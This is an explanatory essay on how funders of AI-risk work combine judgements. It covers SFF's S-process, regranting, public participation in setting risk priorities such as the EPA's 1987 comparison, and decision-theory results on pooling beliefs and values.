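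The Synthetic Mean Recommender is a simulated recommender whose curves are the equally weighted average of the real recommenders' curves. It helps applicants that many recommenders like but few rank first. For example, it accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 for the research organisation FAR AI.

At the example fund, a simulated recommender that averaged X's and Y's scores would fund alignment work, which both rank second under the geometric pool. Averaging the scores could recover some of the gains lost when evaluators have separate budgets, but SFF's simulated recommender directed only about a tenth of the money in 2025.

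### Tracks for particular values

A single enthusiastic evaluator can secure a grant, but if nobody on the panel cares much about, say, political freedom, work on it will do badly however the program combines their judgements. Separate tracks can prevent this by giving places to evaluators chosen because they care about a particular value.

In its 2026 announcement, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says its Freedom Track seeks work on avoiding concentrations of authority and using AI to strengthen freedom, while its Fairness Track seeks work on using AI to "empower the disempowered". It doesn't describe either track as protection for minority values. SFF says the Main Track has a larger budget because it hopes that track will support freedom and fairness along with many other values.

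In 2025 SFF's tracks reserved places for recommenders more than they reserved money. All recommenders could consider applications from any track, and they did so often enough that SFF called the division between tracks less meaningful. The Fairness Track directed less money than the low end of its estimated range, so that range was not a guaranteed budget. Applications flagged only for fairness still got $3.6m, at least half of which must have come from outside that track. Applications flagged only for freedom got $1.11m, a small fraction of what the Freedom Track spent.

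The 2026 main round kept the three tracks, with $10–20m for the Main Track and $2–4m for each of the others. The themed rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement have their own recommenders and budgets, so climate projects don't compete with AI safety projects for the same money. SFF wants these rounds to fund work that may not have found support in earlier rounds, which is closer to protecting neglected values.

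SFF had already held a round on a single subject in 2024, when it distributed $4.1m for safeguards built into AI hardware, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. SFF planned to announce the results of the 2026 main round in September and those of the themed rounds by the end of November, but it doesn't seem to have published any by early October.

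### The case for curves

A yes-or-no vote shows only whether evaluators think an applicant deserves money, while curves also show how strongly they prefer that applicant to the alternatives and when they would stop funding it. Ruth put the coup-prevention team first, but after $100,000 she thought the lab could make better use of the next dollar, which a vote on two fixed grants would not have shown.

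The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) can also reuse the curves for a larger budget without asking anyone new questions. After the 2025 round, it simulated adding another $5m or $15m and published the results for other donors in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would get $220,000 of an extra $5m and $1.21m of an extra $15m. Manifold for Charity would get $580,000 and $780,000. A donor following these results would therefore divide $5m quite differently from $15m.

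The recommenders don't need to share a moral theory. One could care mostly about human rights and another about the number of lives saved, and both could still draw curves showing what each extra dollar is worth. The funder still has to compare the recommenders to decide how much money each one directs. Tallinn may base that comparison on trust or experience rather than a theory, but his curves for the recommenders serve the same purpose as the weights in a moral parliament.

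Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure and has helped develop the software, argues that the process also produces better criticism. Staff at a foundation share a reputation and so have reason to show the funder a united front, whereas recommenders with different outlooks criticise each other's evaluations in front of the funder. He was replying to *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, in which a critic worried that recommenders would compete to tell funders what they want to hear. Both effects seem likely, and which is stronger probably depends on how willing the funder is to reward people who disagree with him.

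### One number for facts and values

A curve combines a forecast, a valuation and an estimate of what a grant would change. When two recommenders draw different curves, the funder can't tell which of the three they disagree about.

Suppose X and Y are recommenders for the example fund and both accept its forecasts of 3% for a pandemic and 5% for a seizure of power. Y rates the next dollar at 2.7 for pandemic work and 1.0 for power-seizure work, while X rates it at 1.2 and 3.0, so they disagree only about values. But someone with X's values would give the same ratings as Y if they thought a pandemic had a 6.75% probability and a seizure of power 1.67%. Better forecasts could change that person's mind, but not Y's values.

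Recommenders also write notes, which can explain their reasons, and the funder can ask questions. That helps only if the notes separate forecasts from judgements of importance. If Tallinn wanted to replace one recommender's forecasts with a pooled estimate, he couldn't do it from the curve alone and would have to ask for a new curve.

The numbers may also measure strength of preference less accurately than they seem to. A recommender in the 2021 round thought that honest estimates of impact should often differ by factors of ten or more, but nobody entered numbers that far apart. If that is right, the curves work more like rankings, and small differences between them don't mean much.

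Applicants can gain by asking for more money because of the shape of the curve. Suppose the first dollar given to each of two organisations is worth 10, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at $100,000 for one and $1m for the other. After each has received $50,000, the next dollar is worth 5.0 at the organisation with the smaller budget and 9.5 at the other. An organisation that can make a plausible case for a bigger budget will therefore often get more money, even if its best projects cost no more than its rival's.

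Some recommenders draw curves they don't believe. A 2026 Main Track recommender reports in *SFF is very suboptimal* that, for every applicant, a colleague's curves put the value of money beyond $1.7m at zero. The colleague changed some of the curves after the two discussed them. A recommender who thought they might be the colleague replied that the figure made more sense in context.

### Who the recommenders are and how much they know

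Results depend heavily on who takes part and how much the funder trusts them. In 2025 the Freedom Track's members directed an average of $4.7m each, nearly eight times as much as the Fairness Track's. Two of the Freedom Track's three members, Mowshowitz and Nell Watson, had also served on it in 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The 2026 critic thought several of that year's recommenders were predictably bad choices. A funder can respond by sending less money through a weak recommender, but only if it notices the weakness.

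Recommenders also have little time for each application. SFF told them in 2026 to expect 30 hours of work, but the critic found that the required tasks alone took much longer. One task was to glance at 150–200 applications in an hour, or roughly 20 seconds each. The critic doesn't think they read any application in full. Another recommender from the same round endorsed the whole account.

The head of the company that runs SFF replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 of about 200 proposals, and that they divided up the deeper investigations. But 50 opinions in 30 hours still allows only 36 minutes for each, and less once meetings are counted. People who are short of time rely on what they already know, which favours organisations with friends or admirers on the panel.

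Barring people from funding organisations where they have a conflict of interest limits the most obvious favouritism, but it can also exclude the person who knows an applicant best. In 2021, recommenders with a conflict could answer questions about an organisation but otherwise stayed out of the discussion. Other people could still fund it, which protects applicants better than a vote would because they need only one other supporter.

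That same feature makes it easy for a bad project to get money. Suppose a project is harmful, and each of twelve recommenders has an independent 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one wants to fund it is 72%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Discussion should lower the figure, but a recommender who remains convinced can still recommend the project. In 2025, Ovelle Bio received a $667,000 recommendation, although at least two recommenders publicly disowned it.

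A 2021 recommender suggested letting people enter negative values for harmful projects and showing those values to everyone. This would at least distinguish projects that aren't worth the money from those that are worse than nothing. But if negative values automatically reduced a grant, recommenders could use them to block work they merely disliked.

Recommenders can also misstate their positive values. If two of them like the same applicant, one can score it low, let the other pay and save money for something else. Mowshowitz thinks SFF is unusually good at getting people not to do this and at shutting out those who try.

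Despite these problems, the 2026 critic guessed that SFF's grants achieve over half of what a better system could with the same budget. The critic blamed most of the shortfall on how SFF runs the process and was hopeful about a new version that Habryka was building.

### Regranting and following an evaluator

Regranting is simpler. A funder gives somebody a budget to spend on their own judgement, as Manifund does with its part-time grantmakers. Grants can go out quickly, but the funder has to set the budget before seeing the proposals, and nobody else needs to hear the argument for a grant before it is made.

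SFF's speculation grants combine regranting with the S-process. Applicants to the main round wait about five months for a decision, but a group of 30–40 people can approve urgent grants at any time. The group approved over $8m in April and May 2026. If the main round later recommends money for the same organisation, the earlier grant counts towards that amount.

Regranters who stay in their role can also look for projects that don't exist yet. This can take weeks or months of work for each grant, and a recommender who serves for a single round can't promise a founder money after that round. In 2024, SFF set up an Initiative Committee that makes grants without waiting for applications.

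In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) describes a new system that lets several donors follow the same evaluators. Each evaluator ranks uses of money in a "funding order" that shows when to move from one project to the next. Donors rank evaluators in the same way, and can also fund projects directly. If two donors with equal budgets want a project to receive up to $100,000 and $150,000 respectively, they split the first $100,000 and the donor with the higher limit pays the remaining $50,000.

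The first round is expected to distribute $15–25m. Tallinn has offered $10m if other donors match it, and Coefficient Giving's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, tentatively plans to give about $5m. Habryka suggests that donors who don't already trust an evaluator spend about ten hours reading evaluations and watching debates, or about 50 hours if they want to choose projects themselves. Recommendations are due by 23 October 2026.

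Evaluators normally receive 2% of the money they direct, so one who directs $2m earns $40,000. The fee pays for careful work but also gives evaluators a reason to recommend what donors already like. Donors can see most of the evaluations and compare them before giving, which should make flattery easier to spot.

Lightcone Commons also includes regranting, in which a donor can give a "direct grantor" a budget for immediate grants. If the grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round allocates money to it, the first $10,000 of that money goes back into the grantor's budget. Grantors who spot good projects early can therefore keep making grants after those who choose badly have run out of money.

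The system has no special tracks, because Habryka thinks they are too opinionated for neutral infrastructure. Donors can't block each other's grants, so a single animal welfare donor could fund animal projects even if everyone else objected. But if no such donor joined and no evaluator took up the cause, those projects would get nothing, whereas SFF's themed round sets aside $2–4m for them.

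## Letting public priorities guide the money

Tallinn chooses whose curves to follow and other donors choose whose advice to take, but most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm have no part in these choices. A private donor can reasonably spend money on what they value. But a government agency spends taxpayers' money, so if its priorities differ from theirs, it should explain why to them.

### Why the public should have a say

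If a company's AI systems put people at risk without their consent, those people have a claim to help decide which dangers their government tackles first, even if they know less than the experts. William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), said Americans had already decided to share such decisions about pollution with the public and were unlikely to back away from that, according to EPA Journal (1987).

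People also care about things that a count of deaths leaves out. The psychologist Paul Slovic and others have found that people mind a risk more when they dread it, didn't choose it or can't control it. Flynn describes a comparison of 15 risk experts with 40 members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic group. The League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while the experts ranked it 20th. The League members ranked X-rays 22nd, and the experts ranked them 7th. Patients usually agree to an X-ray, but few people get to decide whether a reactor is built near them.

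Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because Slovic found that laypeople estimate yearly deaths fairly well when asked for deaths instead of "risk". People who used AI to seize power might kill few people but still end everyone else's say in how they are governed. A funder that counted only deaths would rate such a takeover low, much as Stakeholder Y does.

### How public concern can misdirect money

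Publicity also affects which risks people worry about. Frederick Allen, an EPA policy official, wrote in EPA Journal that people often overestimate dramatic, well-publicised causes of death and underestimate familiar ones that kill one person at a time. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, some Americans drove instead of flying, although driving is more dangerous.

Suppose an agency could save 20 lives by spending $10m on radon, a radioactive gas that collects in homes, or two lives by cleaning up a notorious waste site. Choosing the waste site would cost 18 lives. Some people would still choose it, perhaps because the residents never accepted the danger. But most people who tell a pollster that waste worries them have never considered that trade, so the poll can't show whether they would accept it. (These numbers are invented.)

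Funders who let the news guide their budgets will also tend to respond late to new dangers. Journalists can more easily cover a chatbot that gives somebody dangerous medical advice than an AI takeover, which has no past victims to interview.

### The EPA's comparison of 31 problems

The EPA compared public and expert priorities in the 1980s. Its head, Lee Thomas, had about 75 of its managers and experts compare 31 environmental problems. They ranked the problems separately for cancer, other health effects, ecological damage and harm to welfare (such as damage to materials). They published the results in February 1987 as *Unfinished Business*, concluding that the agency's priorities were "more closely aligned with public opinion than with our estimated risks" (quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Comparative Risk*).

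Allen compared their rankings with polls from 1984 to 1986, in which the public's concerns covered 15 problems. These are some of the largest gaps:

| Problem | Public's rank | EPA experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical waste disposal | 1 | Medium to low |
| Chemical plant accidents | 3 | Mixed, or medium to low |
| Indoor air pollution | 10 | High for health |
| Chemicals in consumer products | 11 | High for health |
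| Global warming | 15 | High for ecology and welfare |

In the polls, 76% of people called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" problem, but only 16% thought toxic waste was close enough to threaten their own health. Both sides can use these figures, because people may have cared about strangers who lived beside a dump, or they may have worried about a problem they knew mainly from the news.

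Global warming is the best example of a risk the public can overlook. Allen thought people ranked it last because few had heard much about it, its effects lay far in the future and it had no single culprit.

The comparison doesn't prove that the EPA wasted money, because the experts rated the risk that remained after existing controls. As the campaign newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News reported, a risk may have been low because the agency was already working on it. In the example fund's terms, the experts estimated *p × b* but not *s*, the effect of extra money. They also deliberately left out whether a risk was voluntary, familiar or within a person's control, so they and the public were partly answering different questions.

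Public opinion reached the budget mainly through Congress, which passed laws about the problems that worried voters. *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (Morgenstern, 1987) lists detailed laws, political and public pressure, bureaucratic habits and poor data as obstacles to setting priorities objectively. Thomas wanted risk comparisons to influence the budget more, but thought they could never be the only factor while the law required the agency to take specific actions.

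His successor, William Reilly, asked EPA's Science Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, to review the work. In *Reducing Risk* (1990), the board praised the attempt but found that some rankings depended more on judgement than on data. Because the 31 problems matched the agency's programmes, the experts had compared pollutants with sources of pollution and with groups of people exposed to it. Problems without a programme, such as the loss of natural habitats, were missing.

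The board's health panel doubted that anyone could yet rank health risks accurately. It named the four problems with the strongest evidence of high risk: outdoor air pollution, workplace chemicals, indoor pollution and contaminated drinking water. The ecology panel put habitat destruction, species loss, ozone depletion and climate change in its highest-risk group, and oil spills and groundwater pollution in its lowest.

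The board recommended that the EPA direct its efforts, and whatever part of its budget it controlled, where they could reduce risk most. But it accepted that public concern reflects values such as justice and equity, and that science shouldn't be the only basis for policy. It told the agency to balance science and public concern, but didn't specify in any of its ten recommendations how much weight public concern should get. According to EPA Journal (1991), Reilly used the report's release to start a national debate on whether science should set environmental priorities.

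*Unfinished Business* didn't immediately lead the EPA to move its money. GAO, Congress's auditor, later repeated the finding that the agency's funding followed public opinion more closely than scientific assessments. A similar exercise in Maine found the same pattern in the state's budget.

### Ranking risks after study and discussion

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method for finding out what people think after they have studied the choices, whereas polls record what people think beforehand. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001) explains that earlier rankings had described risks inconsistently, and that nobody had checked whether the results were valid or reproducible.

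The basic division of labour, according to EPA's *Continued Development of Methods for Characterizing and Ranking Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks*, is that experts describe the risks and a jury-like group of laypeople ranks them. A later version for homeland security, which the researchers tried with 26 members of the public in 2012, worked like this:

1. Researchers chose ten hazards, such as hurricanes and anthrax attacks, and 17 attributes to describe them, such as yearly deaths, psychological damage and whether individuals can control their exposure.
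2. They reviewed over 400 publications and wrote a four-page summary of each hazard.
3. Participants read the summaries, and each person ranked the hazards.
4. Each person then ranked the attributes by importance. The researchers worked out what order of hazards this implied, and participants considered why it differed from their first ranking.
5. The group discussed the hazards and agreed on a ranking.
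6. Each person made a final ranking, which could differ from the group's.

This took five to six hours, and each participant received $100. The table shows how closely participants agreed before and after the process in several studies. The figures are average correlations between pairs of participants, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

| Participants | What they ranked | First ranking | Final ranking |
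|---|---|---|---|
| Risk managers | Dangers at an invented school | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Laypeople | Hazards in an invented county | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| Laypeople, group 1 | Homeland security hazards | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Laypeople, group 2 | Homeland security hazards | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Laypeople, group 3 | Homeland security hazards | 0.15 | 0.54 |

Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001) report in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* that the 218 participants in the school study were highly satisfied with their groups' decisions, and often agreed on the ranking even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most. The study of the invented county extended the method to ecological damage, but only 23 laypeople took part, according to Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2004) in *Ecological Risk Ranking*.

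Participants in the homeland security study rated their satisfaction with the group rankings at 4.8 out of 6, and their support for sending the rankings to the government at 4.5. They ranked natural disasters above most kinds of terrorism. Although half of them considered at least 15 of the 17 attributes, rather than deaths alone, their final ranking was close to one based only on expected deaths, with a correlation of 0.83. If that result holds more widely, study and discussion would remove much of the conflict between public and expert priorities.

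Some of the agreement may be due to social pressure, since the group's ranking predicted people's final answers better than their own first ranking did. Still, Hurricane Sandy struck between the first and second workshops, and there was no sign that it made later participants more worried about hurricanes. With so few people, the study could easily have missed such an effect. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) compares the method with a nationally representative US survey and finds that deliberation produced better-informed rankings with less evidence of bias.

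The participants disagreed most about a terrorist nuclear explosion. One group ranked it first and another sixth, largely because they couldn't agree on whether it was likely. Some argued that terrorists had never used a nuclear weapon, and others that weapons always spread eventually. A citizens' panel on AI takeover would probably also get stuck on whether a takeover is likely, as the example fund's forecasters have.

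Officials have used the method too. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* describes how the US Department of Homeland Security adapted it to agree on which cross-border threats stand out.

### A citizens' panel for the example fund

A fund shouldn't multiply these rankings by its forecasts. Participants rank the whole risk, and the summaries include average deaths per year, so the rankings already reflect probability. But the fund can use the weights people give to the attributes, as long as the attributes describe only what would happen if the event occurred.

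Suppose experts score the example fund's three threats from 0 to 100 on three attributes, and a panel of citizens divides 100 points among the attributes according to how much each matters:

| | Citizens' weight | Takeover by misaligned AI | AI-assisted pandemic | Seizure of power by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 50 | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| Loss of political freedom | 30 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
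| Difficulty of reversing it | 20 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Badness with these weights | | 100 | 47 | 51 |

With the geometric mean of the panels' odds, power-seizure work scores 2.55, alignment work 2.31 and pandemic work 1.41. If the fund counted only deaths, pandemic work would come first with 2.40 and power-seizure work last with 0.50. The experts' facts and forecasts are the same in both cases, so the citizens' values change where the money goes. With the arithmetic mean, alignment work scores 5.25 and ranks first whether the fund uses the citizens' values or counts only deaths.

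Whoever chooses the attributes has a lot of power. If the experts had left out political freedom and the citizens had kept the other two weights in the same proportion, pandemic work would score 1.89 and power-seizure work 1.50. Alignment work would then get the money, although nobody had changed their mind. A fund should therefore let citizens add attributes before they set the weights, and ask people who disagree about AI to write the summaries together. Otherwise the panel could face the same complaint as the Summit survey, that its reading list favoured one threat.

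A public body that distrusts weights could instead reserve a fixed share of its budget, say 20%, for whatever the panel ranks first. If that money achieved nothing, the body would lose at most a fifth of the good it could have done, assuming its other grants have constant returns.

### What the public thinks about AI risks

Surveys about AI, like the EPA's polls, can fail to separate ignorance, forecasts and values. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard University event began, the audience's average estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 50.5%. The 1,321 AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%.

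This gap is probably much larger than the one between researchers and the general public, because people who worry about AI are more likely to attend such an event. The wording also differed slightly, the audience chose from ranges instead of giving exact numbers, and AI had advanced a lot since 2023. The question didn't ask how much people would mind, so even a representative sample would only have shown what they expect. A public funder would need to ask about both.

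It also helps funders to know whether people have noticed a danger. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) surveyed 960 people in the US using scenarios in which generative AI fails. Eight experts checked what kind of failure each scenario showed. A survey like this can help distinguish people who missed a failure from people who saw it and weren't bothered. A funder has a reason to respect the second group's low concern, but the first group may only need more information. Many participants thought users and the public should help deal with the risks, alongside government and industry.

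Saeri and colleagues found that experts' priorities don't measure danger alone either, so some of the gaps between experts and the public may be differences in values.

### Public involvement and other ways of knowing

Members of the public have had a direct role in some decisions about AI. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. A model trained on the resulting principles was as capable as one trained on principles from Anthropic's staff, and showed less bias. Most people can picture how they would like a chatbot to behave, but it's much harder to say whether the next $10m should go to alignment or biosecurity.

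Funders can also support public involvement without letting the public decide how to divide their money. Humanity AI, for example, funded a project on AI and civics, but that grant doesn't determine how it sets its budget. A funder that claims to follow public values should publish how it chose the participants, what they read and how their answers changed the amounts, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the public's views affected its spending.

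Some critics within the effective altruism movement think funders exclude useful ideas before anyone compares priorities. They argue that because money for AI safety is growing so fast, overlooking good projects has become a bigger danger than funding bad ones. They think even Coefficient Giving's four worldviews are too similar, because all four judge work by measurable outcomes. They want funders to recognise knowledge that people can gain only by taking part in an activity and that is hard to explain in a grant application.

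They would also count efforts to strengthen democracy, such as citizens' assemblies or campaign finance reform, as AI safety work, because a government that serves a few rich interests is unlikely to regulate AI well. They suggest giving small budgets to grantmakers from unfamiliar backgrounds, then expanding whatever shows unexpected value after six to twelve months.

But bad projects are often hard to explain in advance too. The critics suggest, for example, mindfulness training for AI safety researchers. It might help, but so might hundreds of other things, and a funder needs some reason to try this one first. Staff time is still scarce, even if money isn't. A review after a year works only if the results are visible by then, and they won't be for a project meant to prevent a disaster in 2040.

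These replies are good reasons to keep the experiments small, but not to avoid them. The example fund could spend 1% of a $100m budget on twenty grants of $50,000, chosen by people its usual advisers don't know. It would lose at most $1m, unless a project caused harm.

### Whose valuations should count

Even with a perfect survey, a funder must decide whom to ask. An AI takeover or a pandemic could affect everyone alive, but Americans make up only about 4% of the world's population. A US agency that follows American taxpayers' priorities therefore ignores most of the people at risk, while one that gives everyone an equal say may spend the money in ways its taxpayers would reject. Future generations can't answer a survey. GiveWell faced a similar choice and gave donors' answers more weight than those of people in the countries where its grants are spent.

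The argument from consent also applies more strongly to some institutions than to others. A company that builds a dangerous system imposes a risk on people, and a regulator that permits it accepts that risk on their behalf, so both need a good answer to the objection that nobody asked the people affected. A private donor who funds pandemic defences instead of alignment research hasn't made a takeover more likely than it was before. The donor may still have chosen badly, and the public's values may be a better guide than the donor's own, but people generally don't need to consent before somebody reduces a danger they already face.

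## Whether beliefs and values can be pooled separately

A common method is to pool probabilities and values separately, then multiply them. A fund might take its probabilities from forecasters and its values from a citizens' panel. Most of the example fund's calculations have worked this way. Each group answers the questions it is best placed to answer, and the fund can replace a bad forecast without changing the values. But economists have known since 1979 that this method can make a fund reject a programme that all its advisers support.

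### A programme that both advisers support

This case and its numbers are invented. A fund is considering a programme to put the data centres that train the most capable AI systems under a public body. The body will use emergency powers to halt AI development if loss of control over AI turns out to be a real threat, and will run AI as a public service if not.

The fund's two advisers agree on all of this, but they disagree about how likely the threat is to be real and which result they would welcome. Adviser 1 would welcome a halt and thinks a state-run service would waste a useful industry. Adviser 2 would welcome the public service and thinks emergency powers would be worse than living with the danger. Doing nothing scores 0.

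| | Chance the threat is real | Value if real | Value if not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser 1 | 80% | +1 | −2 | +0.4 |
| Adviser 2 | 20% | −2 | +1 | +0.4 |
| Average of the two | 50% | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Adviser 1 expects a value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = +0.4, and Adviser 2 expects 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 1 = +0.4, so both tell the fund to go ahead. The fund averages their forecasts and their values separately, gets −0.5, and turns the programme down. A different rule for pooling the forecasts wouldn't change this result, because the averaged value is −0.5 whether or not the threat is real.

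The fund could give one adviser more weight. If it adopts Adviser 1's forecast of 80%, it will approve the programme as long as Adviser 1's values get at least 78% of the weight. If the body has only a 55% chance of obtaining its emergency powers when the threat is real, and otherwise does nothing, Adviser 1 expects +0.04 and Adviser 2 expects +0.58. Both still approve, but the fund will approve only if Adviser 1's values get more than 94% of the weight. As that chance falls towards 50%, the weight needed rises towards 100%.

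The same thing happens in reverse if the public service is the uncertain part. A fund whose forecast is from 20% to 80% must copy one adviser's forecast and values completely to approve every version that both advisers like.

### The impossibility theorems

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that this problem is general. Each member of their group has probabilities and values, and prefers whatever has the highest expected value. They asked for a procedure that meets four conditions:

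1. The group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities.
2. The group's values depend only on the members' values.
3. If all members give the same probabilities, the group adopts them.
4. The group never chooses an option when every member prefers another one that is available. This is the Pareto condition.

Only a dictatorial rule for beliefs meets all four conditions, which means the group must take its probabilities from one member alone. Means, medians and weighted averages all violate the Pareto condition for some combination of advisers and options.

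In 1989 Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved a version of this result for two Bayesians, meaning people who assign probabilities, update them by Bayes's rule and maximise expected value. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* gives a sharp form of it. If two people differ in both their probabilities and values, a Bayesian observer who respects their agreements must adopt both from the same person.

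For larger panels, Mongin imagines an insurer who asks several experts to rank possible versions of a new policy. The insurer has to adopt one expert's probabilities if the experts' values are varied enough, and one expert's values if their probabilities are varied enough. A stricter Pareto condition also requires the insurer to side with an expert who has a preference when all the others are indifferent. If the experts vary enough, the insurer can't meet this condition even by copying one of them.

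The conflict doesn't arise in every decision, and a fund can check where to expect it. For two people with probabilities *p₁* and *p₂* and values *b₁* and *b₂*:

*average of (p × b) = (average p) × (average b) + (p₁ − p₂) × (b₁ − b₂) / 4*

The left side averages the advisers' own expected values. Separate pooling with arithmetic means keeps only the first term on the right. For the computing programme, the omitted term contributes 0.6 × 3 / 4, or 0.45, from the case where the threat is real and another 0.45 from the case where it isn't. The total, 0.9, is the gap between +0.4 and −0.5.

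The missing term is zero whenever the two people agree about either the probability or the value. Suppose X believes Panel 1 and Y believes Panel 2. The panels disagree only about takeover, and X and Y both rate takeover at 100, so separate pooling gives exactly the average of their own scores and can't overturn anything they agree on. If Y rated takeover at 50 instead, their own scores for alignment work would average 5.13, but separate pooling would give 3.94. Separate pooling will also give a fund a lower score for alignment work than the average of its advisers' own scores if the advisers who think takeover most likely also think it would be worst.

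### Agreement for opposite reasons

Adviser 1 supports the computing programme because they believe the threat is probably real, while Adviser 2 supports it because they believe the threat probably isn't real. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement spurious.

Adviser 1 supports the programme only if the chance of a real threat is above two thirds, and Adviser 2 only if it is below one third. No single forecast would satisfy both, so if the advisers agreed on a forecast, at least one of them would stop supporting the programme.

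Mongin assumes that all the members can defend their preferences, and attributes the problem to how their reasons are distributed rather than to irrationality. Someone who decides for a group needs a reason to rank one option above another, and the fact that everyone prefers it isn't enough. Everyone may want a bridge, for example, without having considered how it would redirect trade. The decision-maker therefore has to look at people's reasons, and when those contradict each other, there is no common reason to adopt.

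*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives a simpler example. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at +1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5, so each must think his chance of winning is above five sixths, or about 83%, and they can't both be right. A bystander who followed the Pareto condition would have to conclude that the duel is better than no duel.

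In 1968 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa described a position almost exactly like a funder's. He consulted experts about how likely various scenarios were and how desirable the outcomes would be. He noticed that the experts could all prefer one option while their averaged probabilities and averaged values favoured another, and he thought the averages gave the right answer.

A serious objection to Raiffa's view is that the fund overrules two people in favour of a 50% forecast that neither of them holds, though nobody has shown that either is wrong. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) strengthens this objection by pointing out that one-off future events, such as a hypothetical war in 2060, may have no objective probability, so rational people can go on disagreeing about them. Loss of control over AI is surely an event of that sort. But the objection shows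 only that both advisers' forecasts are reasonable. It doesn't supply a forecast on which the programme is a good idea by both advisers' values.

### Respecting agreement only where beliefs are shared

Gilboa and colleagues use a weaker Pareto condition that applies only to options for which all members agree on the probability of each outcome. If every member is indifferent between two such options, the group must be too.

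A group meets this condition exactly when it pools both beliefs and values linearly. Its probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities, with weights that add up to 1, and its values are a weighted sum of the members' values. The two sets of weights can differ, so a fund could weight members by track record when pooling forecasts and equally when pooling values.

Surprisingly, a condition about shared beliefs determines how to pool conflicting ones. The proof starts with an event that all members think has a 50% chance. Each member is indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. The group must be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a 50% chance. The rest of the proof extends this to other events and shows that the group's probabilities must be weighted arithmetic means of the members' probabilities.

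Geometric pooling fails this first step. Suppose both of a fund's panels give a 50% chance that a safety test finds no problem. Panel 1 gives 40% to one fault and 10% to another, and Panel 2 gives the reverse. The geometric means are 50%, 20% and 20%, which add up to 90%. Rescaling them to add up to 100% raises the chance of no problem to 56%, although both panels said 50%.

The theorem allows zero and even negative weights, so it doesn't rule out a dictator without further conditions. A linear pool with equal weights still rejects the computing programme.

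### Groups that have to learn

If a fund pools forecasts by taking their arithmetic mean, the result can depend on whether it does so before or after news arrives. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) shows that this difference in timing can reverse a group's decision.

His example is another duel. Both gentlemen value winning at +1, but Gentleman 1 values dying at −5, while Gentleman 2 doesn't mind dying. Gentleman 2 may have a better weapon, and would win if he did. Gentleman 1 puts the chance that he has one at 10%, and Gentleman 2 puts it at 70%. Then everyone learns that he doesn't have one. The table shows the value of a duel to the group, using averaged values throughout.

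| How the group pools beliefs | Before the news | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | −0.75 | +0.08 | −0.19 |
| Geometric mean | −0.74 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

With the arithmetic mean, the group favours the duel if it pools first and opposes it if it updates first. The group therefore can't stick to a plan, and somebody could steer its decision by delaying the news. At a fund, a staff member could change which grant won by holding back a test result until the panels had reported.

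Dietrich requires a group to maximise expected value, update by Bayes's rule, and change its view only slightly when its members change theirs slightly. The group must also respect agreement among its members, but only when they share all their beliefs. The only rules that meet these conditions combine values linearly and beliefs geometrically. The group multiplies the members' probabilities for each possible state of the world, each raised to the power of that member's weight, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. With only two states, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of odds.

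Dietrich's condition on agreement is weaker than the one in the linear theorem because people can share a belief for opposite reasons. Two people may both be sure that Brexit harms the British economy, one because she thinks the government's advisers said so and were right, the other because he thinks the advisers denied it and were wrong. Their shared belief rests on a disagreement about the advisers, so Dietrich doesn't want it to bind the group.

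The theorem doesn't cover a case with only two states, such as the computing programme, where ruling out one state establishes the other. It applies once the fund also considers evidence, such as whether a safety test will have a worrying result. Geometric pooling gives 50% for the computing programme, so a fund that follows Dietrich and weights the advisers equally also rejects the programme.

Under both theorems, a fund should average its values, so the dispute is only about how to pool beliefs. A fund that corrects the arithmetic mean by reweighting its panels after new evidence needs to keep their old forecasts, because Dietrich notes that weights based only on people's current views can't solve the problem unless one person gets all the weight.

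He also conjectures that only a rule that is dictatorial for beliefs could satisfy his conditions together with the stronger Pareto condition in the linear theorem. If he is right, a fund has to choose between respecting every forecast its panels share and being able to update consistently. Consistent updating matters more to a fund that commits to a five-year plan and revises it as evidence arrives. A fund that collects new forecasts for every grant round and discards the old ones loses less by using the arithmetic mean.

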